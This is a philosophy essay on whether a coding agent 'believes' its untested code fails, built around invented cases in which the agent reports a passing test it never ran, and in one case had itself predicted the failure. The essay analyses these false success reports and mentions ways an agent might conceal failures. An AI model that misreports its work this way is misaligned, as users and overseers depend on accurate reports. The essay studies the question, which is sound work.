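# Does a language model believe its code fails if it never worked that out? Dispositional and occurrent belief about unexamined code

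## The question, and four cases to test the answers on

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, writing programs and running them. A user describes a task in ordinary language. The agent works on it for minutes or hours, then writes a short report of what it did, and many users read little else.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that computes the median of a list, and a test for it. The agent writes both and reports that the test passes, but it never runs the test, although it could. The test actually fails, for an ordinary reason. If anyone had shown the model the same function and asked what it returns on the test's input, the model would have answered correctly. A false success report is a coding agent's untrue statement that its program works or has passed its tests.

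Did the model believe that its code fails? One might say it did, because it had all the information it needed to work that out and would have told anyone who asked. One might also say it had no opinion, because it never considered the matter. The answer affects whether its false report could be a lie. Philosophers argued over the same question about people long before language models existed, and their four main answers also lead to different conclusions about the model.

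### How the model produces its report

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, a single call to the model gives a probability for every possible next word, and the usual next step is to sample one. Each call is a forward pass. A program adds the sampled token to the text and runs the model again, so a report of fifty words takes at least fifty passes.

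Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay the same while the agent works. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a temporary list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Later passes can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so something the model worked out while writing the test could influence the report even if it never appeared as text.

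The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take in a single pass, so longer work has to go through the text. Many models write out reasoning before they act or answer, and every token of it becomes input to later passes. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next pass without deriving it again internally. Written reasoning is therefore further computation, and it may let a model reach a conclusion that it could not reach in one pass.

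### Occurrent and dispositional, explicit and implicit

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, without implying faith or hesitation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has an occurrent belief, one that is active in thought at the moment (some authors call this a judgment). The rest of the time he has a dispositional belief, which is not active but can become so. We talk about many things in both ways. For example, we can say "Corina runs a six-minute mile" even when she is asleep, provided there are conditions under which she would run one.

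The number of planets raises a different problem. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but a mind could hardly store a separate entry for each of these. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations therefore distinguish explicit belief, whose content is represented in the mind or system, from implicit belief, whose content is not represented, for instance because it follows quickly from content that is. On a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Daniel Dennett, quick derivation may be enough for implicit belief. But quickness is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates what a person implicitly believes from what she could work out but does not yet believe.

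An explicit belief can be either dispositional or occurrent. If Harry's memory stores his opinion of plaid, the belief is explicit all day but occurrent for perhaps a few seconds, when he thinks about it. An implicit belief is probably always dispositional, since bringing its content to mind would mean representing it.

Writers use these terms differently, which can confuse anyone who reads further. Some use "dispositional" for what is here called "implicit", which treats the two distinctions as one. Others prefer "tacit". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that you tacitly believed Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, though the idea had never occurred to you. Social psychologists use "implicit belief" for attitudes, often racist or sexist, that conflict with the ones a person consciously endorses. That sense is not relevant to the agent's case.

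According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a language model's active attitudes would be in its activations, and inactive ones that can become active would be in its weights. This seems natural enough for the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it fits a belief about the agent's code less well. The weights have not changed since the agent wrote the function a few minutes ago, so they can hold what the model learned about Python and about medians, but nothing about this function in particular. If the model has a standing belief that this function fails, the belief has to rest on the weights together with the text of the code, and perhaps on hidden states left over from writing it.

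### The four cases

The cases are invented, and simpler than real work. In each of them the agent could run its test, does not, and reports that the test passes. The differences lie in what the model wrote beforehand and in what it would say to someone who asked for a straight prediction. Three of the cases share this code:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs)//2]

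assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

Python counts positions from zero, and `//` divides and drops the remainder. For a list of four numbers, `len(xs)//2` is 2, and position 2 holds the third number, which is 3. The median of an even-length list is the mean of its two middle numbers, here 2.5. The test compares 3 with 2.5 and fails. The function is correct for lists of odd length, so the mistake is easy to make.

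In the **computed case**, the model predicts the failure in its written reasoning. It writes that the list has four elements, the function will return 3, and the test expects 2.5, so the test will fail. It then reports that the test passes. If asked, it would repeat that the code fails.

In the **quick case**, the reasoning covers only the plan, which is to sort the list, take the middle element, and add a test with an even number of entries. It doesn't predict whether the test will pass. If someone asked what the function returns on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and whether the test passes, the model would immediately answer, without written working, that it returns 3 and the test fails. It would give the same answer however the question was worded. The case specifies the text and the answers, but not whether hidden states already encoded the prediction while the model was writing its report.

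The **unstable case** has the same code and the same bare plan, but the model's prediction changes with the wording of the question. When asked "What is wrong with this function?", the model points to even-length lists and predicts a failure, but when asked "This passes, right?", it agrees. Each wording produces its answer nearly every time, so neither answer is due to chance in sampling.

The **costly case** needs a different program. The Collatz rule takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd; one repeats the rule until the number reaches 1. The agent's function counts the steps and gives up after 100 of them:

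```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        if count == 100:
            return -1
        n = n//2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3*n + 1
        count += 1
    return count

assert steps(97) != -1
```

Starting from 97, the sequence goes to 292, then 146, then 73, and reaches 1 after 118 steps. The function stops after 100 steps and returns -1, so the test fails. In its reasoning, the model wrote only that a limit of 100 should be ample for small inputs. If asked for an immediate answer, it would guess that the test passes, but with room to write out the sequence, it would reach the limit after a hundred lines of arithmetic and predict failure.

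A model might remember that 97 takes 118 steps, since that is the most for any number below 100 and texts on the Collatz problem mention it. Such a model would belong in the quick case. The Collatz case supposes a model that has to work the number out. The code determines the outcome just as firmly as the median function does, but getting from the code to the answer takes much more work. If implicit belief depends on quick derivation, that difference matters a good deal.

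### The doubt that models believe anything

All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives reasons for doubting that. He distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. If you give a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, you are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The model handles that question in the same way whether the text is about the Moon, Frodo's return to the Shire or "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is.

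The whole system is at least a candidate for having beliefs. But Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering program also fails to qualify, because a system has beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. A program that only exchanges text with its user can't check what it says against the world.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he is concerned with when the word "belief" is apt and intends no metaphysical verdict. Some readers had taken the argument in his original paper as proof that language models could never believe anything, though that paper denied it. He thinks the word belongs in situations where a creature finds something out and changes what it says and does. For example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and a person walks over, looks in and reports back. A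 simple chatbot cannot do that. Less caution is needed as systems acquire more ways to act, and running Python code is one of his examples.

A coding agent thus has a much stronger claim to belief than the question-answering programs Shanahan had in view in 2022, because it can check its code by running a test. It did not do so in the four cases, but Shanahan requires the ability to check, which an agent can have without using. The subject matter also helps, because the code and the rules of Python determine what `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns, whereas no amount of text guarantees that a claim about Burundi's location is true. Predicting a program's output also looks more like reasoning than like recalling where a country is, and Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason than whether they believe, because the validity of an inference does not depend on what its premises are about.

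His doubt still has force as a point about evidence. When a model writes "this test will fail", we learn that those words were a likely continuation, but it takes further argument to show that they express a belief. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that one could just as well call the model a mere number cruncher. They argue that if its training objective justifies the higher-level description "token predictor", similar reasons justify a description at a slightly higher level still. Goldstein and Levinstein try to refute several sceptical challenges, including the objection that a system fed only on strings of text cannot understand prompts about the external world, but even they call the data on models' dispositions to act indecisive.

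### Asking the question with the doubt left open

We can ask what the agent believed without first settling that argument. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems that people converse with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs best rationalise its behaviour, define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, so he doesn't have to defend their theory.

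The drawback is that even very simple systems have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers admits in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the layout of the flat. Congdon thinks the term applies too widely to be of much use. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as a prompt casts it as a villain, and that a state so easily reversed is better described as a prediction fitted to its context. The objection is strong for the unstable case, where rewording the question is enough to change the answer, but much weaker for the quick case, where every ordinary way of asking gets the same reply.

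Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, has a more demanding substitute. He thinks that believing something is partly a matter of conscious experience, such as a readiness to feel surprise if it turns out false. Belief*, with an asterisk, drops that part. It keeps the dispositions to behave, along with those cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of behaviour. A language model might have a belief* that P if:

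- it would consistently output P, or words to that effect, when someone asks about P directly;
- it would frequently output P when P is relevant to other things it is writing;
- it would rarely deny P, profess ignorance of P, or deny what plainly follows from P given its other beliefs*;
- where P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some Q that matters to the text ahead, it would commonly output Q or enter a state that makes Q easier to output later;
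- these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not meet these conditions in general. He had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. He found models impressively stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Models have changed a great deal since then, and his conditions are more useful than that verdict. Under these conditions, the agent's false success report counts against a belief* that the code fails in each of the four cases, because it denies the failure just where the failure is relevant. How heavily it counts is less clear, because the condition includes the word "rarely" and Schwitzgebel wants the ascription to be only good enough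 for the purpose at hand.

Both substitutes emphasise behaviour. A representationalist, who thinks that believing requires an internal representation, will not accept that a quasi-belief or a belief* shows what the agent believed in her sense. But she can use another pared-down notion that Chalmers describes, the generalized propositional attitude, which a system may have whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat's representation that the temperature is now 60 degrees is an example. She can then ask whether anything in the model represented the test's failure and played the right role in what the model did next, while leaving open, as Shanahan does, whether the model has a mind.

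## The view that belief needs a representation, stored or quickly derived

Representationalists think that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Much of the view's appeal is that it lets beliefs cause what people say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it again for several days. Then Kai and their daughter watch a video about molluscs, the fact comes back, and Kai tells her that snails have both male and female organs. Kai seems to have said this because of a belief about snails. If the belief is an item in memory that the video brought back, it can literally be a cause of what Kai said.

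An explanation of this kind would also help with coding agents. Suppose two agents each report that a failing test passes, though each would admit the failure if asked. The first had an active representation of the failure and wrote the opposite anyway. The second had no such representation and wrote "the test passes" because reports on finished tasks usually contain those words. We could never tell the two apart by their answers to questions, but a representationalist can say that only the first reported success contrary to its own belief.

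Belief takes more than having a representation, because people also represent what they merely hope or imagine. Jerry Fodor held that we think in sentences of an inner language, and that a person believes that P when she has a sentence meaning P that plays a belief-like role. The sentence must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what she wants. Philosophers metaphorically describe such a sentence as being in her "belief box". A robot built on this plan could store a sentence meaning that water is H2O, then retrieve it to answer someone who asked which elements make up water.

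A representationalist doesn't have to believe in inner sentences. Fred Dretske used the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down towards the sediment, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. For Dretske, the magnet represents the direction of safe water because its function is to indicate that direction. He didn't think bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide what the creature does. On an account like this, a pattern of numbers in a language model could be a belief without resembling a sentence.

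### Weights, activations and a program written minutes ago

Chalmers places a model's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations, the temporary numbers that make up its hidden states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide representations in the same way. This division fits the familiar picture of memory as a warehouse from which we fetch beliefs when we need them.

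Experiments give this view some support for general knowledge. In work that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations at different layers to see which would bring it back. Apart from those just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By retraining that layer, researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people who wanted to see it to fly to Rome. The edit thus changed more than one memorised sentence, but the edited model still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called".

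The agent's program doesn't fit this mapping, because the weights contain nothing about it. That leaves only activations, which correspond to occurrent belief in this mapping. But we are asking about a longer-lasting belief about the code, one that the agent could have held from writing the function to writing its report.

Such an opinion could be stored in the context, meaning the text so far and the hidden states the model has already computed from it. In the computed case, the text includes the model's own sentence that the test will fail, and every later pass can use it. This is close to a literal belief box. But the text may also include the user's mistakes, abandoned guesses and comments in other people's code, and the model should not treat all of that as true. The model's sentence counts as a belief only if the model is ready to rely on it, for example by rewriting the function if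 someone asks for working code.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that could rule out lasting beliefs in language models altogether. Its premises are that you believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you are obliged to do something only if you are able to. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so if it can learn only through its weights, it can't change its mind and therefore has no beliefs.

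They reply that a model also learns from its prompt. For example, models often do better on a question about Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2 with an ideal Bayesian reasoner on tasks like this, and found that GPT-2 learned quickly and kept improving with more examples, much as the ideal reasoner would. So a model's occurrent representations respond to evidence, although the representations in its weights don't. If Helton is right, a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The representations in its weights would still guide its output without being beliefs.

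If we accepted this, the agent could not have had any dispositional beliefs, including the belief that its code fails. I think this conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that any lasting belief would have to be in the weights alone. Suppose a user tells an agent early in a session that the team has moved its database to a new server. The agent works on other things for an hour and then connects to the new server. Something in the agent changed in response to evidence, and the change lasted even though the weights stayed the same. The weights and the context together can therefore meet Helton's condition even if the weights alone can't. The change is lost when the session ends, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that people forget things too.

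### Beliefs that nobody has stored

All of this concerns representations that the model formed. In the quick case, it may not have represented that the test would fail, so a representationalist who wants to say that it believed this needs the idea of implicit belief. The planets example gave representationalists a separate reason to want that idea. Dennett proposed that a person implicitly believes whatever she can quickly derive from her explicit beliefs.

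Chalmers gives a more extreme example. A system that believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief that p or q, for every q. This is a problem for what he calls thought logging, the project of building a tool that lists an AI system's attitudes over time, because a complete list would never end. He suggests that the tool could list only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or search for those that meet a given criterion.

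A list of dispositional beliefs may hide differences that we care about. A model asked whether Paris is the capital of France may look the answer up almost directly. If it's asked whether Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, it may look up the same fact and then apply general machinery for the word "or". Another network could store the whole disjunction and look that up instead. The list would have the same entry for both, but damage to the machinery for "or" would affect only the first network's answer. We could count only what a system can derive with less than a certain amount of computation, but then we would have to choose the amount, and it's not obvious what we gain by talking about belief instead of describing the mechanism.

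Part of the answer is that a description of the mechanism may do little to help someone decide whether to trust the agent's report, since she wants to know what the agent took to be the case. Still, the objection shows that "it could have derived that" covers very different situations, and that a representationalist needs to explain which derivations count.

Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by thinking of beliefs as maps, but this doesn't help much with programs. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine, so nobody needs to store or derive that further fact. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from the coast changes too, without any extra inference. You can't read the value of `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` off the text of the function in the same way. You could picture the sorted list with position 2 marked and see the 3, but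 you would have to do most of the derivation to make that picture.

Another example in the literature is a chess computer that nearly always brings its queen out early. This habit results from how its many specific strategies work together. The computer has no representation that it should bring the queen out early, nor any from which this quickly follows. A representationalist could still say that such a system has an implicit belief, because it acts as if it had one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if a pattern in behaviour is enough for belief, her position may end up as one on which representations don't matter.

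Implicit belief has a further problem, which I think is the most serious one for our question. Representationalism seemed attractive because it explained how a belief could cause a report, but an implicit belief has no representation of its own, so it can't cause a report in that way. In the quick case, the model would have derived that the test fails if asked, but nobody asked, and a derivation that never happened didn't influence what the model wrote. The code was in the context and could have influenced the report, but it would also have been in the context of a model that couldn't work out what the code does.

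### What follows from the code

Why require that the derivation be quick? We could simply say that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs:

> If you believe p₁, …, pₙ, and q follows from p₁, …, pₙ, then you believe q.

Logicians call this closure under consequence. It has absurd results for programs like ours, because a program's text, its input and the rules of Python together determine its output. Anyone who read `median` and knew Python would believe that the test fails, which may sound acceptable, but anyone who read `steps` would also believe that it gives up on 97. Someone who read a short program for computing the trillionth digit of pi would believe the right answer about that digit. A reader of any program that eventually stops would believe that it stops, even if it took centuries to do so.

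A believer of this kind is logically omniscient. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, notes that someone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, would know all of its theorems. According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, closure conditions apply regardless of an agent's reasoning abilities, memory or time to think. These factors separate the case that takes a lot of work from the quick case, so a theory that ignores them can't explain the difference.

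Something similar happens in theories of representation. On Dretske's definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein give it, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions. So a state that carries some information also carries any information that follows logically from it. Suppose a model's hidden states fix the exact text of `steps` and its test. Given the rules of Python, the test is certain to fail, so these states carry the information that it fails, even though the model would guess that it passes.

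A representationalist therefore has to ask what the model does with the information. Chalmers finds two main ideas in theories of mental content, that what a state represents depends partly on what it carries information about and partly on how the system uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. An observer who could see only the network's record of the moves might work out where every piece is, even if the network had never done so. To find out whether the network itself represents the board, researchers alter the supposed representation and check whether the network's next move changes to match. By the same standard, a hidden state represents that the agent's test fails only if altering that state would suitably change what the agent writes or does.

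The philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to defend something close to logical omniscience. He held that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 seems also to believe that the cosine of 0 is 1. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, and that a person can fail to realise that "the cosine of 0 is 1" expresses a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers have followed him.

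Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, accepts that some cases work this way. Someone outside in a T-shirt can feel that it is warm, but might say he doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit because he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. In a harder case, Schwarz imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. A friend could explain that the opponent will move a bishop, that Schwarz will then have two possible replies, and that each leads to mate. None of this would be news to Schwarz, who had all the information but had not put it together in a form he could act on. He thinks this is a failure of access rather than ignorance.

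The agent's mistake about `median` looks very similar. The model knows every fact the derivation uses, so we could explain the failure without telling it anything new. The same is true of the Collatz function, though the explanation would be much longer.

Schwarz doubts that the usual formal models describe such failures well. Some of them allow a person to give some probability to impossible situations, but it is unclear which impossible situation he had in mind when he made his bad move. He certainly didn't think that the bishop was unable to move. Other models, which go back to David Lewis, divide a person's information into fragments that she may fail to combine. Schwarz finds these more promising, but they don't explain why someone can combine two or three pieces of information but not seven or eight. He suspects that the real problem is retrieval. The mind stores information in various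 formats, and it may be too hard to convert it into the format that a task requires, or the relevant part may be poorly indexed.

This seems to me a better description of the unstable case than any list of beliefs. The model has the same information about lists of even length each time, but "What is wrong with this function?" prompts it to use that information and "This passes, right?" doesn't.

Being able to work something out quickly does not guarantee believing it, either. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man miscounts his change and complains that the cashier got it wrong. His complaint shows that he believes the change is wrong, but by the test of quick derivation he implicitly believes it is right, because he could recount the coins in his hand in a few seconds.

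Philosophers who define beliefs by their typical causes and effects often allow for this. They hold that someone who considers propositions that obviously imply P will typically come to believe P, if she believes those propositions and isn't already committed to P being false. A coding agent that plans its function, writes it and reports that the test passes may be committed to the test passing. If so, the quick case is more like the miscounted change than like the number of planets.

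### A cutoff at one forward pass

To keep quick derivation as a test of belief, we have to decide how quick the derivation must be. We could say that a model implicitly believes whatever it can work out in a single forward pass, without writing anything down. This would at least tie the cutoff to a real limit of the model's architecture.

The number of layers limits how many steps the model can work through without writing any down, when each step needs the result of the last. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can use only the previous layer's output for earlier tokens. To get through a longer chain, the model has to write out some of the steps.

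The proposal gives the expected result in the two clearest cases. Working out `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` takes only a few steps, and by assumption the model needs no written working for it. `steps(97)` runs for a hundred steps before it stops, and each step depends on the previous one. A model that had to go through them all would probably need to write them down. The number of steps in a program is only a rough guide, though, because a model may have learned a shortcut.

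This view is harder to defend in other cases. Suppose a model gets the median question right only after writing "four elements, so index 2", while a model with a few more layers might answer at once. It would be odd to say that the second model believed the test fails and the first had no opinion. We aren't this strict with people either. A person believes that there are fewer planets than days in a fortnight even if she first has to remind herself that a fortnight has fourteen days. We could allow a model ten tokens of working, or fifty, but then we would be choosing the cutoff ourselves again.

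The passes that wrote the report did not have the question "Does this test pass?" in their input. So the claim that the model could work out the answer in one pass is about a different pass, which never happened. We also have to decide which questions count, because in the unstable case the model may need only one pass to reach either of its answers. The proposal would then imply that the model believes both that the test fails and that it passes.

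A single pass may be a good measure of how easily a model can reach a conclusion, but I don't think it separates what the model believes from what it doesn't, because a model that could have worked something out may not have done so when it wrote its report.

### What the view implies about the four cases

In the **computed case**, a representationalist can say that the model believed its code fails. The model explicitly represented the failure when it wrote its prediction, which stayed in the context, available for use. This assumes that the written sentence played the role of a belief. If deleting the sentence and any hidden states that repeat its content wouldn't change what the model later says or does about the code, that would be good evidence that the sentence was only text. The false report alone doesn't show this, since people who lie also say the opposite of what they believe.

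The quick case leaves open whether the model worked out internally, without writing it down, that the test fails. If it did, and the resulting hidden states were available to guide its behaviour, it had an explicit belief, and probably an occurrent one. If it did not, it might still have an implicit belief under the quick-derivation test. I think a representationalist should resist this, because the supposed belief could not have caused anything in the report, and the model may already have been committed to the opposite. She can say that the model had all the information it needed but never concluded that the test fails.

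In the **unstable case**, the model probably has some general knowledge in its weights about medians of even-length lists. Finding out whether it applied that knowledge to this function while writing its report would again require examining its hidden states. Its answers don't settle this, because it reaches different conclusions depending on the question. Without some sign that it represented the failure at the time, a representationalist has no reason to say it believed the function fails.

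The model in the **costly case** did not believe that its code fails. That conclusion follows from the code, but deriving it takes a hundred steps that the model never took. If anything, the model believed that the test passes. It had written that a limit of 100 should be ample for small inputs, and since 97 is a small input, it follows quickly that the function will not give up.

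## The view that belief is a disposition to answer, act and bet

Dispositionalists think that believing something means being disposed to act, answer and react as if it were true. Salt in a packet is soluble because it would dissolve in water. A coding agent could likewise believe that its test fails without representing the failure anywhere, provided it was ready to behave as a believer would. In the quick case, the model was ready to say that the test fails, but most dispositionalists require much more than a ready answer.

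Gilbert Ryle considered belief a "multi-track" disposition, which Schwitzgebel explains in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* as one made up of tendencies to do many different kinds of things. Ryle's example was a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She says so, objects when someone denies it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. Ruth Marcus instead described belief as a single, very broad disposition to act as if something were so, given one's desires, needs and circumstances.

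Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*, makes the role of desire more explicit. You believe that P if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to get you what you want in a world where P and your other beliefs were true. Suppose our agent wants the user to have a working function. Handing over `median` unchanged would achieve this only if the function worked, so by this definition, doing so is some evidence that the agent believed it worked.

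Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, extends Ryle's list to include more of a person's inner life. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will go there when he wants one, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if he opens the door and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (relating to conscious experience), respectively. Together, such dispositions make up a stereotype of someone with that belief, and Joe has the belief if he matches the stereotype well enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how good the match must be depends partly on why we are asking.

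### Rudolfo the tax lawyer

Dispositionalists accept that something inside a person produces all this behaviour, but they deny that it has to be anything in particular. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alien named Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) adds that he files his clients' forms by 15 April and gets anxious when a form might be late. We don't know what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that taxes are due on 15 April.

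If belief requires a certain internal architecture, we may have to scan Rudolfo before saying what he believes. If we don't have to, the right dispositions guarantee the right architecture, and the requirement adds nothing. If we do, we don't know whether Rudolfo has any beliefs about tax, however many returns he files. We would then need a new word for what he shares with human tax lawyers, and Schwitzgebel thinks that this word would be more useful to us than "belief".

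A reader of Schwitzgebel's *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023), an earlier version of this argument, objected that if the dispositions and the representations always occur together, we could just as well say that the representations are the belief. Schwitzgebel answered that he is happy to call something a representation if having it just is being prone to act and think in certain ways. The Rudolfo example is also less helpful for language models than it first appears, because Schwitzgebel stipulates that Rudolfo has conscious experiences like ours.

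Schwitzgebel also considers the reverse case, in which an alien called Breana has a stored representation that microbes live under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. But she would never say so, plan on it or be surprised to learn that it was false, and nothing could prompt her to remember it. He thinks it would be strange to insist that she believes it. By the same reasoning, a hidden state that encoded the test's failure but did not affect what the model was disposed to say or do would not be a belief. Many representationalists would agree, since they require a representation to play the right role. They disagree with dispositionalists about systems that have the dispositions but no matching representation.

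Schwitzgebel allows that human belief may work through representations. They would count as beliefs because they produce the right dispositions, so studying them would explain how a creature manages to believe things. But he doubts that minds store contents as simple as "there's beer in the fridge". In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he suspects that this picture is a cartoon of something far more complicated, which he compares to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems.

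### What a believer in failure would do

Suppose an agent believed that the test on `median` fails. If someone asked whether the test passes, the agent would answer no. It would refuse a bet on the test passing, except at a very low price. If it wanted to supply working code, it would add a line to average the two middle numbers, or at least say in its report that it had not run the test and expected trouble. If someone ran the test and showed it the failure, it would treat the result as expected. It would also be ready to conclude that functions that call `median` may get wrong numbers. A person might also feel uneasy about the report, though nobody knows whether a language model could.

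In the quick case, the agent left the function alone, added no hedge and wrote that the test passes. The false report counts against a belief that the code fails, just as it counted against a belief*, because such a belief includes a disposition to report accurately on the code.

How much a denial counts against a belief depends on whether something other than a lack of belief explains it. Joe may tell a guest he has no beer because he wants to keep it for himself. We would still say he believes the beer is there, since his other dispositions remain and he'll act on them once the guest has gone. But if he understood the question, had no wish to lie and still said there was no beer, we would naturally conclude that he didn't realise it was there.

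An intention to deceive would excuse the agent's report in the same way. Schwitzgebel points out that people who pretend to believe something still rely on what they really think when they plan the deception. An agent hiding the failure might tell the user not to run the test, or choose only odd-length lists for its examples. It would probably also hide the failure from a user who asked. The model in the quick case would tell anyone who asked about the failure, so concealment is a poor explanation of its report.

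### Measuring belief with a bet

Belief comes in degrees, and a standard way to measure them is to offer bets. Take a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the test passes and nothing if it fails. The highest price that the model would pay for this ticket is its degree of belief that the test passes. If we call that degree *p*, the ticket's expected value to the model is

> *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* dollars,

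so it expects to gain at any lower price and to lose at any higher one. This assumes that the model wants dollars, or points that stand in for them, and cares equally about each one.

Suppose that in the quick case the model would pay at most 5 cents for a ticket on `median`. Its degree of belief that the test passes is then 0.05. If it is consistent, it would pay up to 95 cents for a ticket that pays when the test fails. It would refuse the first ticket at 60 cents because it would expect to lose 55 cents.

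We can think of the report as a bet too. Suppose that the alternative is to admit that it hasn't run the test. Compared with that, the agent gains 1 point from a success report if the test passes and loses 4 points if it fails. The expected value of reporting success is

> *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4 points,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. At 0.05 it is −3.75. So an agent with these stakes that reports success acts as if it were more than 80 per cent sure that the test passes, though it would pay only 5 cents for the ticket.

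The conflict might come from the measurement. Offering the model a ticket prompts it to think about the test, whereas it wrote its report without that prompt. We also assumed the stakes. An agent that lost nothing when a report turned out to be false would report success at any degree of belief above zero, and we would learn very little from its report. But if the stakes are right, no single number describes the model's attitude. Schwitzgebel thinks this is often true of people, because they can match the pattern for a belief in some respects but not in others.

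The price the model would pay for a ticket may also change with the wording of the question. Suppose that in the unstable case the model would pay 90 cents for a ticket on success after "This passes, right?" and 90 cents for a ticket on failure after "What is wrong with this function?". Someone who used both wordings could sell it both tickets for $1.80. Exactly one ticket would pay out $1, so the model would lose 80 cents whether the test passed or failed.

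### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel thinks that when someone has only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold it. He calls these cases "in-between". Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he'll need another route. On each of the next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge anyway. Juliet, a philosophy professor, argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but she is more surprised by an insightful comment from a black student than from a white one. It isn't quite right to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that Juliet believes all races are equally intelligent, and it isn't quite right to deny it either.

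Juliet's case also shows a gap between dispositional belief and judgment, Schwitzgebel's word for an occurrent belief. Whenever she considers the matter, Juliet judges without doubt that the races are equal. That judgment really occurs in her mind, but it has not changed her expectations or her grading. If we took her sincere statements as the whole of what she believes, we would leave out both, and they are what her students most need to know about.

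Ben made the right judgment and then failed to act on it, whereas the agent in the quick case would have made the right judgment but never had occasion to. In both cases, what they do unprompted doesn't match how they would answer if asked. So the quick case is an in-between case too, if we count the whole pattern. When asked, the agent matches the stereotype of someone who thinks the test fails, but when it writes the report, it matches the opposite stereotype.

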